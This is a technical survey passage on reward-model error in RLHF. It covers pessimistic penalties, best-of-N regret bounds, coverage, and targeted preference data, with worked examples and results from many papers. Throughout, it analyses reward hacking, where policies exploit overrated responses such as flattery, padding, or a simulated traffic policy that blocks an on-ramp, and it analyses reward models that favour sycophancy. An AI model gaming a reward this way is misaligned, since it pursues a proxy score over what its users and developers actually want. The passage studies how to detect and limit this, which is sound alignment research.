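| 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 13.5% | 13.8τ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 | 98.0% | 18.4τ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000002 | 99.9998% | 27.6τ |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | no advantage is enough |

When a response's probability falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of a million, but the score advantage needed only doubles. Optimization can therefore reach responses that sampling from the same policy would almost never produce. Real training may approach the exact optimum in the table only gradually, or stop before reaching it.

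A defender of the third category could define it relative to the sample size, so that it includes any response about which the available data provide almost no information. This would match the developers' situation, but the boundary would shift with every new batch of comparisons, and the category would include much of what statisticians already call estimation error. The stricter definition, which requires a probability of exactly zero, has a clear boundary but leaves out most of the rare responses in the table. With a million comparisons, the reward model's score for a response of probability 10⁻¹² comes from pretraining, architecture and the optimizer, just as it would if the probability were zero.

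## What pessimism can fix, and whether the cause of the error matters

Some pessimistic methods estimate how uncertain the learned reward is, and others measure how far a response or policy is from the data. The cause of the error matters much more for methods that estimate uncertainty.

### Uncertainty penalties and distance penalties

An uncertainty penalty estimates how much the learned reward would change if annotators had labelled a different sample. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

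adjusted reward = r − λ·u

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and u is usually the disagreement within an ensemble of models. The book describes u as what the models do not know because data are limited. Pessimistic maximum likelihood follows the same principle, with a confidence set instead of an ensemble.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the comparisons into separate subsets, train one policy on each with a cautious form of DPO, and favour responses to which every policy gives a reasonable probability. Each comparison is in only one subset, so if a response looks good because of a chance label, usually only one policy will give it a high probability.

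This reasoning depends on realizability and correct labels. If annotators enjoy flattery, all the subsets contain the same bias and the policies make the same mistake. For their guarantee, Barla and colleagues assume that the true reward generates the labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. They also treat every response as a separate item in a finite table, so the class can represent any bounded reward.

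A distance penalty, such as the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF or the χ² penalty in χPO, measures how far a response or policy is from the data. It can be useful whatever causes the reward model's errors far from the data.

The two kinds of penalty can have almost the same formula. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalize the Mahalanobis distance between the reward model's internal representation of a response and its representations of the reference policy's responses. This distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the reference responses vary little. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were outliers by this measure. Miao and colleagues also prove that their penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective.

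In Zhu and colleagues' linear setting, if annotators compare independent pairs of the reference policy's responses, the covariance of the feature differences is twice the covariance of the features. Their penalty, measured from the average response, is then f/√2 times the Mahalanobis distance (ignoring the small term λ). It differs from a distance penalty in its multiplier. f shrinks like 1/√n as the number of labels n grows, because more labels leave less uncertainty, whereas developers choose the strength of a distance penalty and may keep it fixed as data accumulate.

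### A limit that holds whatever the cause

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how well any method can select responses with an imperfect reward model. The paper takes the reward model as given and describes it by one number, its mean squared error ε² on the reference policy's responses. A shortage of labels, a misspecified model class and biased annotators could all produce the same ε².

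They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below

¼ · √(C·ε²)

relative to every policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C. (The theorem applies when C is at least 16 and no larger than the reference policy allows.) Take ε² = 0.01, which means a typical error of 0.1. With C = 25 the limit is 0.125, and with C = 400 it is 0.5. Drawing more responses from the reference policy does not lower it.

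A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the reference policy gives responses of kind A 4% of the time and kind B 4% of the time. One kind is worth 0.71, and everything else is worth 0. The reward model scores both kinds at 0.35 and scores the rest correctly, so ε² is 0.01. A policy that always gives the better kind has C = 25. But the scores are the same whichever kind is better, so the safest choice is to give each kind half the time, which loses 0.35 relative to that policy. The loss is the same whether the reward model failed to separate A from B because annotators compared too few of them, because they never compared A with B, or because no function in the class can score them differently.

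This is a worst case. A reward model with the same ε² may do much less harm if its errors are on responses that optimization does not favour. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure, which would make their bounds conservative.

Developers may also not know ε², because held-out comparisons reveal it only if they involve the reference policy's responses.

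### Why best-of-N gets worse as N grows

Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. The reward model's average error on the chosen responses is therefore at most √(N·ε²). Huang and colleagues combine this with the risk of missing good responses. Up to a constant, and for large enough N, the regret is at most

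R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward. As N grows, the first term falls because the samples are more likely to include a good response. The second rises because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates.

For example, suppose one response in 20 is good, and its true reward and score are both 1. One in 1,000 is flawed, with a true reward of 0 and a score of 3.16. For all other responses, the true reward and score are both 0. The mean squared error is again 0.01.

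| N | Good response chosen | Flawed response chosen | Other response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 1.0% | 59.2% |
| 77 | 90.8% | 7.4% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 100% | practically 0 |

The average true reward equals the share of good responses, so it peaks at N = 77. The average score keeps rising, so developers who watched only the score would keep increasing N. The best N also depends on how common flawed responses are, which probably varies from prompt to prompt.

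Even with the best N, Huang and colleagues' bound on regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), and they prove that best-of-N cannot do better in general. Reducing the typical error ε by a factor of 1,000 therefore lowers the bound only by a factor of 100. The improvement is slow because N must be large enough to find good responses but small enough to avoid overrated ones.

### Separating the search from the penalty

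Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate parameter for each job. It aims to sample from

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − t)/β)

where r̂ is the learned reward, β is the strength of the penalty and t is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy maximizes the learned reward minus β times the χ² divergence from the reference policy. Under a KL penalty, a response's weight grows exponentially with its score. Here it grows only linearly.

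The algorithm draws N responses, scores them and finds the t for which the average weight is 1. It then goes through a batch of samples one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more sample.

In the example above, the recommended penalty strength is √(ε²/C), or 0.022 for C = 20. The cut-off is then 0.60, and the target policy gives a good response 89% of the time and a flawed one 11%. A larger N only brings the output closer to these shares, because the algorithm stops at the first accepted response instead of searching for the highest score. Best-of-N does slightly better at N = 77, but far worse if N is much too large. The best penalty strength for this example, 0.053, would raise the share of good responses to 94%.

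With the recommended strength β and enough samples, the regret is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), which matches the lower bound up to that constant. Developers rarely know C or ε², so they still have to tune β.

The experimental gains were mixed. Huang and colleagues tested the small language model Phi-3-Mini with four reward models on three sets of mathematics and science questions. They used N = 8,192 for best-of-N and the best β they found for their pessimistic method. The pessimistic method had the higher average accuracy in eight of the 12 combinations, though many differences were within the margin of error. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Huang and colleagues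 suggest that this is because every answer is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case.

Block later co-wrote a partial rebuttal, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block note that well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the χ² method in practice, either in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. They measure performance by win rate against the reference policy instead of average true reward. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks pairs of the reference policy's responses, counting ties as half, instead of by ε². In the example above, this error rate is only about 0.1%, however high the flawed responses score. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by these measures.

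Sriraman and Block still find that best-of-N fails when N is too large, and they propose their own distance penalty to prevent this. Both papers measure the reward model's error on the reference policy's responses, but neither addresses its cause.

### What a familiarity penalty rewards

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that Huang and colleagues' penalty is too conservative, because it treats all unfamiliar responses alike and so prevents the selection of good ones. They penalize each response separately:

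adjusted score = r̂(x, y) − λ·‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

Here T is a set of internal activations in the reward model, and P is a smaller network's prediction of them. The smaller network learns from ordinary responses, so a large prediction error suggests that a response is unusual. Training the smaller network requires prompts and sampled responses but no human labels.

Yu and colleagues sampled responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST, a small public reward model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training questions, then tested it on GSM8K, on the harder math problems in MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the best accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at N = 512.

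| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline, and combining it with the reward model's score worked better than using either alone. On the other two tests, the penalty worked better alone. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the score halved the accuracy at N = 512.

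Used alone, the penalty chooses the response whose activations are easiest to predict, whatever score the reward model gives it. Its success on BIG-Bench Hard must therefore have come from familiar responses being correct more often, not from identifying which scores were reliable.

An example from Yu and colleagues suggests why. A GSM8K question asked for the difference between two people's laundry, and the prompt required the final answer on a marked last line. A long response reached 50 instead of 100 and left out that line, yet the reward model scored it in the 99.8th percentile. The penalty lowered its score, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the missing format. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer only a few possible answers, so an accuracy of 1.7% suggests that the reward model often chose responses with no usable answer.

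Other tests also suggest that the penalty detects unusual text more than it estimates uncertainty about the reward. More powerful predictors matched the activations about twice as closely, but accuracy at N = 512 fell from 81.3–82.2% to 78.4–80.2%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to these predictors also reproducing the activations of unfamiliar responses. The choice of features matters too. When the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 did not exceed 74.9% at any penalty strength.

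The penalty's formula does not depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. The method could therefore help with misspecification as well as estimation error, but only when familiar responses tend to be better than the overrated ones.

### Errors on which the models agree

Ensemble penalties have the opposite weakness: they can miss a very unusual response if all the models overrate it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common ensemble rules are versions of one formula:

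pessimistic reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

The average is over the ensemble's scores. The formula gives the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed with variance σ², the formula gives the mean minus σ²/(2β).

The table applies the formula to two responses that each have a true reward of −1. For the disputed response, eight of ten models give a score of 2 and two give −1. For the other, all ten give 2.

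| | Mean score | Pessimistic reward (β = 1) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed response | 1.4 | 0.43 | −1 |
| Shared error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No choice of β lowers the second response's reward, because there is no disagreement to penalize. Hahami and colleagues warn that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks real uncertainty. They add that ordinary preference labels make this harder, because a near tie and a clear win produce the same label.

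A method that relies on disagreement needs some assumption to rule out shared errors. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states one explicitly. The method discounts rewards where models disagree about an action's value or annotators disagree about its reward. It assumes that

average of |r̂ − r| ≤ f(σ_m, σ_h)

where σ_m is the disagreement among models, σ_h is the disagreement among annotators, and f is some function that increases with both.

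The assumption's strength depends on f(0, 0), the error it allows when all the models and annotators agree. If this is zero, they must be right whenever they agree, which is false if they all overrate flattery. If it is large, the assumption is easy to satisfy but gives little reason to trust agreement. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but the tests used grid worlds, simulated robots and simulated annotators, so they do not show that the assumption holds for human preferences.

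Neither kind of penalty corrects errors on well-covered responses, because both penalties are small for good and bad responses alike and hardly change the ranking. For instance, Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on thousands of responses that contained lists, so a penalty for unfamiliarity would probably not have stopped a policy from adding a list to an otherwise ordinary answer.

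### Good responses far from the data

A distance penalty can also exclude good responses. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that how much pessimism is right for a prompt depends on the distribution of the reward model's scores. In its analysis, choosing the highest-scoring response works better when the upper tail is light, and more caution is needed when it is heavy. Its method estimates how heavy the tail is from the sampled scores and adjusts the penalty to match. This improved on fixed strategies in tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference.

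But scores alone cannot show whether an extreme response is excellent or overrated. A reward model could be accurate on one prompt and badly wrong on another, yet give both the same distribution of scores, and Hsu and colleagues' rule would then treat the two prompts the same way.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, propose removing the distance penalty altogether. They first train a reward model as usual, then fine-tune it to minimize

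(average score of its own best-of-n choices − average score of the reference policy's responses) + β · (loss on the comparisons)

Xu and colleagues fine-tune the reward model to lower the scores of its highest-scoring responses as far as the preference comparisons allow, a method they call PET. They then train a policy on the new scores with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty.

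The PET experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and language models with one billion parameters. The table gives the policy's win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by a larger language model, and its KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (KL 9.2) | 7.2% (KL 192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (KL 11.6) | 40.8% (KL 114.0) |

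Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model failed badly, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table. So a policy far from the data can be good, and a strict KL penalty would have excluded this one. The practical gain over ordinary RLHF was small in this test, since a policy close to the reference won almost as often. The gain was larger when the task was to continue film reviews positively, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and ordinary RLHF scored 91.8.

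Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to best-of-n policies, not to the policy that PPO found. The tests used n = 64 during fine-tuning, and a best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of at most 3.2, whereas the PPO policy reached 114. The theorem also assumes that the true reward lies in the model class and that the data cover the policy used for comparison. The claim that a pessimistic reward model needs no KL penalty therefore rests mainly on experiments with small models.

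PET can prevent harm without learning the true reward. In the flattery example with no flattery pairs, suppose flattery varies symmetrically around its average and is independent of correctness. If the weight on flattery were positive, the responses the reward model scores highest would be more flattering than average, and fine-tuning would lower the weight. If the weight were negative, those responses would be less flattering than average, and fine-tuning would raise it. The weight therefore settles at zero instead of the true value, −1, so optimising the policy against this reward model neither increases nor reduces flattery.

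### Greedy optimization with a KL penalty

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fit the reward by maximum likelihood and use the policy that maximizes it under the KL penalty. They call this greedy because it uses the learned reward without an uncertainty penalty.

It can work because the KL penalty already limits the policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimized policy cannot make any response more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, where τ is the strength of the penalty. For the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is at most g with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of comparisons is at least

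(6/τ) · e^(2/τ + 1) · C₀ · log(K/δ)/g

Here K is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true reward. The coefficient C₀ measures how well the comparisons cover pairs of the reference policy's responses.

This coverage condition is hard to meet if taken literally. Wu and colleagues define C₀ using the frequencies in the dataset itself, so it is infinite if the reference policy can give a response that isn't in the dataset, which is practically always true for text. If they used the sampling probabilities instead, C₀ would be 1 whenever annotators compared the reference policy's own responses.

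The result also depends heavily on τ. The factor (6/τ)·e^(2/τ + 1) is about 121 at τ = 1, 1.8 million at τ = 0.2 and 79 billion at τ = 0.1. The theorem does not contradict the earlier example in which DPO gave a worthless response 99.99% of the time, because that example had 1,000 comparisons and τ ≈ 0.032, for which the factor is about 10³⁰.

The loss g includes the KL penalty, so the guarantee is relative to the best policy under the same penalty. Wu and colleagues' simulations provide little further evidence about pessimism. They used τ = 1 and six possible responses, and compared greedy sampling with methods that seek out uncertain responses instead of avoiding them.

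Greedy sampling removes the need for a separate uncertainty penalty only when the distance penalty is strong enough. The proof treats the reward model's error as estimation error.

### Which claims depend on the name

An uncertainty penalty can protect equally well against different errors when data are scarce, then behave very differently against them as data accumulate. In the flattery example, the true weight on flattery is −1. Suppose the pessimistic method considers every weight within two standard errors of its estimate and scores each response using the least favourable one.

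| Cause of the error | Plausible weights after 10 flattery pairs | Plausible weights after 1,000 flattery pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, but the more flattering response happened to win six of the first ten | −0.89 to 1.70 | about −1.14 to −0.86 |
| Annotators prefer the more flattering response 60% of the time | −0.89 to 1.70 | about 0.28 to 0.53 |

With ten pairs, the two datasets can be identical, so a method that uses only the data must give the same result for both. The range includes zero, so a policy gains no pessimistic reward by changing its average level of flattery. With 1,000 pairs, the method correctly discourages flattery in the first case. In the second, where the labels are biased, it rewards flattery because the additional data has removed the uncertainty that had prevented this.

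If annotators never compare responses that differ in flattery, the protection lasts, but it comes from the range of weights that developers assumed at the start. A distance penalty of fixed strength limits the damage in all three cases, though it also limits useful changes.

The bound √(C·ε²) on the reward model's average error under a new policy is the same whether the error is called estimation error or misspecification. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty of τ = 1, C is at most e, so the average error is at most 1.65ε. The claim that best-of-N can fail when N is too large also doesn't depend on which term is used.

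The cause of the error does matter for the claim that pessimism makes the loss vanish as comparisons accumulate, because that claim requires ε² to fall to zero. With estimation error, ε² falls to zero when annotators compare the reference policy's responses. If the reward model class is misspecified, ε² may level off above zero, and if the labels are biased, it may stay large however well the reward model fits them. The cause also determines whether developers can safely weaken a penalty as their dataset grows, and whether they can treat agreement within an ensemble as evidence that a score is right.

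## What more data can fix: more of the same, the policy's own responses, or targeted comparisons

Developers who collect more data can label more pairs from their existing source, label responses from the policy they are optimizing, or write comparisons that target a particular fault. This choice can matter more than the number of labels. In the worked example, even unlimited pairs gave no information about the reward model's weight on flattery when both responses were equally flattering, while 1,000 pairs that differed in flattery were enough to estimate that weight closely.

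### Dividing the sample size

The coverage coefficient C measures how poorly the data cover a new policy. With n comparisons, the bound on the reward model's error under that policy scales as √(C/n), so the effective sample size is n/C. For example, a million comparisons with C = 1,000 give the same guarantee as a thousand with C = 1.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, prove a bound of this form for preference models. These read two responses together and predict which one annotators would prefer, without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, a pessimistic method loses at most

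4β·√(C/n), where β² = 2·log(|P|/δ)

Here |P| is the number of candidate preference models, one of which must be correct. The loss is the shortfall in the policy's win probability against its strongest opponent, adjusted for KL penalties. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, keeping the loss below 0.1 takes about 54,000 comparisons.

In practice, C may be enormous. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic paper in which the average ratio π/π_ref exceeded e^25, or about 72 billion, during RLHF training. If C were that large, the same guarantee would require about 4 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, and a dataset of a million comparisons would have an effective sample size of 0.000014.

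The ratio in this calculation can be large even when the response looks ordinary, because probability ratios multiply across tokens. Making every token of a 100-token response 28% more likely produces a ratio of about e^25, yet a reward model that learned from similar responses may score the response correctly. The coefficient in the theorem allows for this because it compares the largest average error that a candidate model could make under the new policy with that model's error on the data. It can be far smaller than the probability ratio if the candidates generalize well. A ratio of e^25 therefore makes a guarantee based on probability ratios alone useless, but it does not mean that the reward model is wrong. Ye and colleagues still think it unlikely that developers can learn the best policy from a fixed dataset.

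### Accuracy that does not carry over

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one public preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, to see whether held-out accuracy on one source of comparisons carries over to other sources. The table shows the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter Llama models on three helpfulness datasets.

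| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Every model was most accurate on the source it was trained on. Anthropic Helpful has more than twice as many training comparisons as UltraFeedback, but the model trained on it was less accurate on HelpSteer3 than the one trained on UltraFeedback.

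The study's main experiments tested whether a large model can learn from a small model's labels. A 1-billion-parameter reward model learned from half of a dataset and labelled the other half, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned from those labels. On UltraFeedback, the large model was 1.7 points more accurate than its teacher. When Le and colleagues tested the same two models on Anthropic Helpful, the advantage was only 0.6 points. Adding a penalty for moving the model's internal representations away from their pretrained values raised these gains to 2.3 and 4.4 points, without any new data. The penalty did not always help. A Qwen model trained with it on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 0.3 points on that dataset but was 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

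Le and colleagues also measured the benefit of better labels. On unfamiliar datasets, the models trained with the penalty were on average 5.45 points less accurate than models trained directly on those datasets. Replacing the small model's labels with the original ones would have closed only 0.23 points of this gap. The other 5.22 points would have remained because the original labels also came from a different dataset than the one being tested.

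Extrapolation error does not account for all of the 5.22 points. The datasets differ in coverage, with preferred responses averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, but their labels also come from different judges. Anthropic Helpful records simple human choices, HelpSteer3 combines graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback uses GPT-4's ratings. A model could therefore lose accuracy because the new judges have different preferences. Le and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these causes.

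### Unlabelled samples from the policy

Researchers call a method "online" if it samples responses from the current policy during training, whether or not anyone labels them. Ordinary RLHF is online in this sense, although its reward model usually learns from a fixed dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows what these samples can achieve without labels.

Song and colleagues compare two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires that no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so every possible response needs a reference probability of at least 1/C. Partial coverage applies this limit only to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, while partial coverage is enough for RLHF with bounded rewards.

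For example, suppose the reference policy gives two equally good responses, y₁ and y₂, half the time each and never gives y₃, and the KL penalty has strength 1. If DPO's implicit reward for y₁ and y₂ is just 0.1 too low, the policy gives each of them 45.2% of the time. The remaining 9.5% goes to y₃, which no annotator could have seen. DPO's loss involves only responses in the dataset, so it doesn't penalize y₃. RLHF measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, and that penalty is infinite if the policy gives y₃ any probability.

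Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, adds this missing penalty to DPO. It samples responses from the policy during training and uses them only to estimate the KL divergence. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4.

| Parameters | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
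| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The coverage coefficient based on probability ratios is at least e^KL. For the smaller model, HyPO therefore divides this lower bound by about 55 million, but the coefficient is still above 500 billion. As Song and colleagues note, partial coverage can also be poor in practice. For example, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 can give one response half the time after making it about e^20, or 485 million, times as likely.

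Unlabelled samples keep the policy closer to responses that annotators have compared, but they give the reward model no new information about which responses are better. HyPO would suppress y₃ even if it were the best response. Song and colleagues leave the analysis of newly labelled samples to future work.

### New labels in repeated rounds

Labelling the policy's own responses changes the distribution of comparisons. Ye and colleagues analyse a procedure that does this in rounds. In each round, one policy is optimized under the current preference model, and a second is chosen to produce responses on which other plausible preference models would differ from the current one. Annotators compare the two policies' responses, and the preference model is retrained on all the comparisons so far.

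The number of rounds, T, depends on how often new responses can reveal a disagreement that earlier comparisons left open. The eluder coefficient measures this. For a reward that is linear in d features, it grows roughly in proportion to d, because each surprise settles something about at least one direction. Each round requires

18·T·log(2T·|P|/δ)/ε²

comparisons to bring the loss down to ε. With T = 20 and the same numbers as before, that is about 740,000 per round and 15 million in total. This is a lot of labelling, but the total no longer depends on how far the policy moves from the reference policy. For a large neural network, T could be so large that the guarantee is of no practical use.

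Ye and colleagues tested a simpler version on a language model with 7 billion parameters. A larger preference model stood in for the annotators.

In each of three rounds, the stand-in labelled new pairs, and a new preference model was trained on all the labels so far. The final policy beat one trained with a single round of labels in 78% of comparisons, as judged by the stand-in. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, the final policy's win rate was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the single-round policy.

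These results measure only the policy, so they do not show how much of the preference model's error the new rounds removed. Part of the gain may also come from extra labelling. Finding the most informative opponent was too hard in practice, so Ye and colleagues used the best of four responses, which takes three comparisons per prompt to pick.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) followed repeated repairs more closely, in simulated control tasks instead of language. The initial rewards were hand-written and had known flaws. In a traffic task, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the policy learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody could merge. The other tasks were choosing pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and watering tomatoes in a grid world.

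In each round, their method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with a reference policy's. It then fits a correction to the original reward, using all the comparisons so far. The labels came from the true reward through the Bradley–Terry formula. It is impossible to tell from a misranked pair alone whether the better behaviour scored too low or the worse one too high, so the method starts by assuming that the worse one scored too high.

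This method matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks. After two updates, it was well ahead in every task except traffic. Rewards learned from scratch were less stable, and some policies got worse as more comparisons came in. Even repaired rewards could fail under further optimization. In the insulin task, training the policy for longer than during the repair eventually lowered its true performance.

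The choice of pairs also mattered. One alternative compared the current policy's behaviours with each other, choosing the pairs its reward models were least certain about. It failed to learn a good correction even from many comparisons. One likely reason is that two behaviours from the same policy often share the same flaw. If the cars block the on-ramp in both behaviours, comparing the two provides no information about blocking. Comparing the policy with a reference policy produces pairs that differ in the flaw.

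### Connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure of how well a set of comparisons can settle the rewards of the responses that matter. They call it connectivity:

λ = the smallest value of (average squared difference between f's and g's reward gaps on compared pairs) / (variance of f − g on test responses)

where f and g range over all the reward functions in the class. If λ is small, two reward functions can nearly agree on every comparison but differ widely on the test responses. The bound on the reward model's squared error on test pairs is proportional to 1/λ. In the flattery example, with the newer language model's responses as the test, λ equals s, the share of flattery pairs.

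When each response has its own separate reward, λ measures how well the comparisons connect the responses. In the earlier case, where annotators split their comparisons evenly between A with B and C with D, λ is zero. If developers then use 1% of the comparisons to pair B with C, λ rises to 0.04. If they use 10%, it rises to 0.36.

Pukdee and colleagues calculated connectivity for four public datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and tested it on UltraFeedback responses, using a strong public reward model to determine the correct answers. The margin in the table is the gap between the learned rewards of two responses. Larger margins make errors less likely to reverse a ranking.

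| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, which focus more on safety, gave the least accurate models. But SHP gave less accurate models than UltraFeedback despite its higher connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's smaller margins. Four datasets are too few to establish a general pattern, and they differ in who labelled them and why. In synthetic tests with fixed rewards, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues say finding practical ways to increase connectivity remains an open problem.

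### Comparisons written against a fault

If developers know which feature a reward model overrates, they can write pairs in which that feature varies. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find such features. It reads two responses and suggests which feature led the reward model to score one higher. A second language model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the other. If both scores change as predicted, the explanation passes the test.

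From 50 pairs of responses, this process found six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including preferences for padding, polished language and repetition of the user's own details. To correct such preferences, He and colleagues took existing human comparisons and added an overrated feature to the rejected response, leaving the preferred response unchanged. They compared training on these pairs with training on an equal number of general comparisons. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model is vulnerable to known tricks.

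| Reward model | Test | Original | General comparisons | Targeted comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | All tricks | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | Sycophancy | 68.6 | 66.2 | 72.4 |
| RM-Mistral | All tricks | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | Sycophancy | 77.6 | 72.4 | 78.6 |
| Skywork | All tricks | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | Sycophancy | 79.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |

General comparisons produced 60–71% of the overall improvement, so most of it did not depend on targeting. But they made all three models worse on sycophancy, while targeted comparisons improved two and limited the damage to the third. Scores on a general accuracy benchmark changed by less than two points. He et al. tested the corrected models only on fixed benchmarks and did not optimize a policy against them.

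Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, search for faults in preference models without specifying them in advance. One language model writes a response, and another writes an alternative that makes five preference models disagree as much as possible about the pair. Developers could then ask annotators to compare the pairs with the most disagreement. The experiments treated an AI judge's answers as correct.

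Disagreement among the five models helped identify errors but missed some. On ordinary held-out pairs, the models' average prediction was wrong 24.3% of the time. The error rate was 40.6% on the tenth of pairs with the most disagreement and 8% on the tenth with the least. Training the two language models raised the share of generated pairs that were both flagged for disagreement and wrongly ranked from 4.4% to 9.6%.

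Those figures count errors per generated pair, but labels usually cost more than generation. The preference models wrongly ranked 29.7% of the flagged pairs from the trained language models, and 34.3% of all pairs the same language models produced before training. An annotator would therefore have found more errors per label in the pairs produced before training, although the search might find different and more harmful errors. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the errors they found makes the preference models more robust.

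### Exploits that nobody has labelled yet

Once annotators correct the response that the reward model overrates most, optimization moves the policy toward the next most overrated one. Repeated labelling can still work if corrections generalize. For example, if fifty exploits all depend on flattery, correcting the weight on flattery removes them together. The eluder coefficient roughly measures how many times a new response can reveal an error that earlier labels did not correct, and repeated labelling is promising only if that number is small.

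Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. Their proof assumes noiseless labels on every pair of behaviours the two policies could produce, and a reward that fits all those labels. They don't prove that the policy will stop changing. Developers can also stop optimizing. The reward model's errors then no longer matter on responses the final policy never gives.

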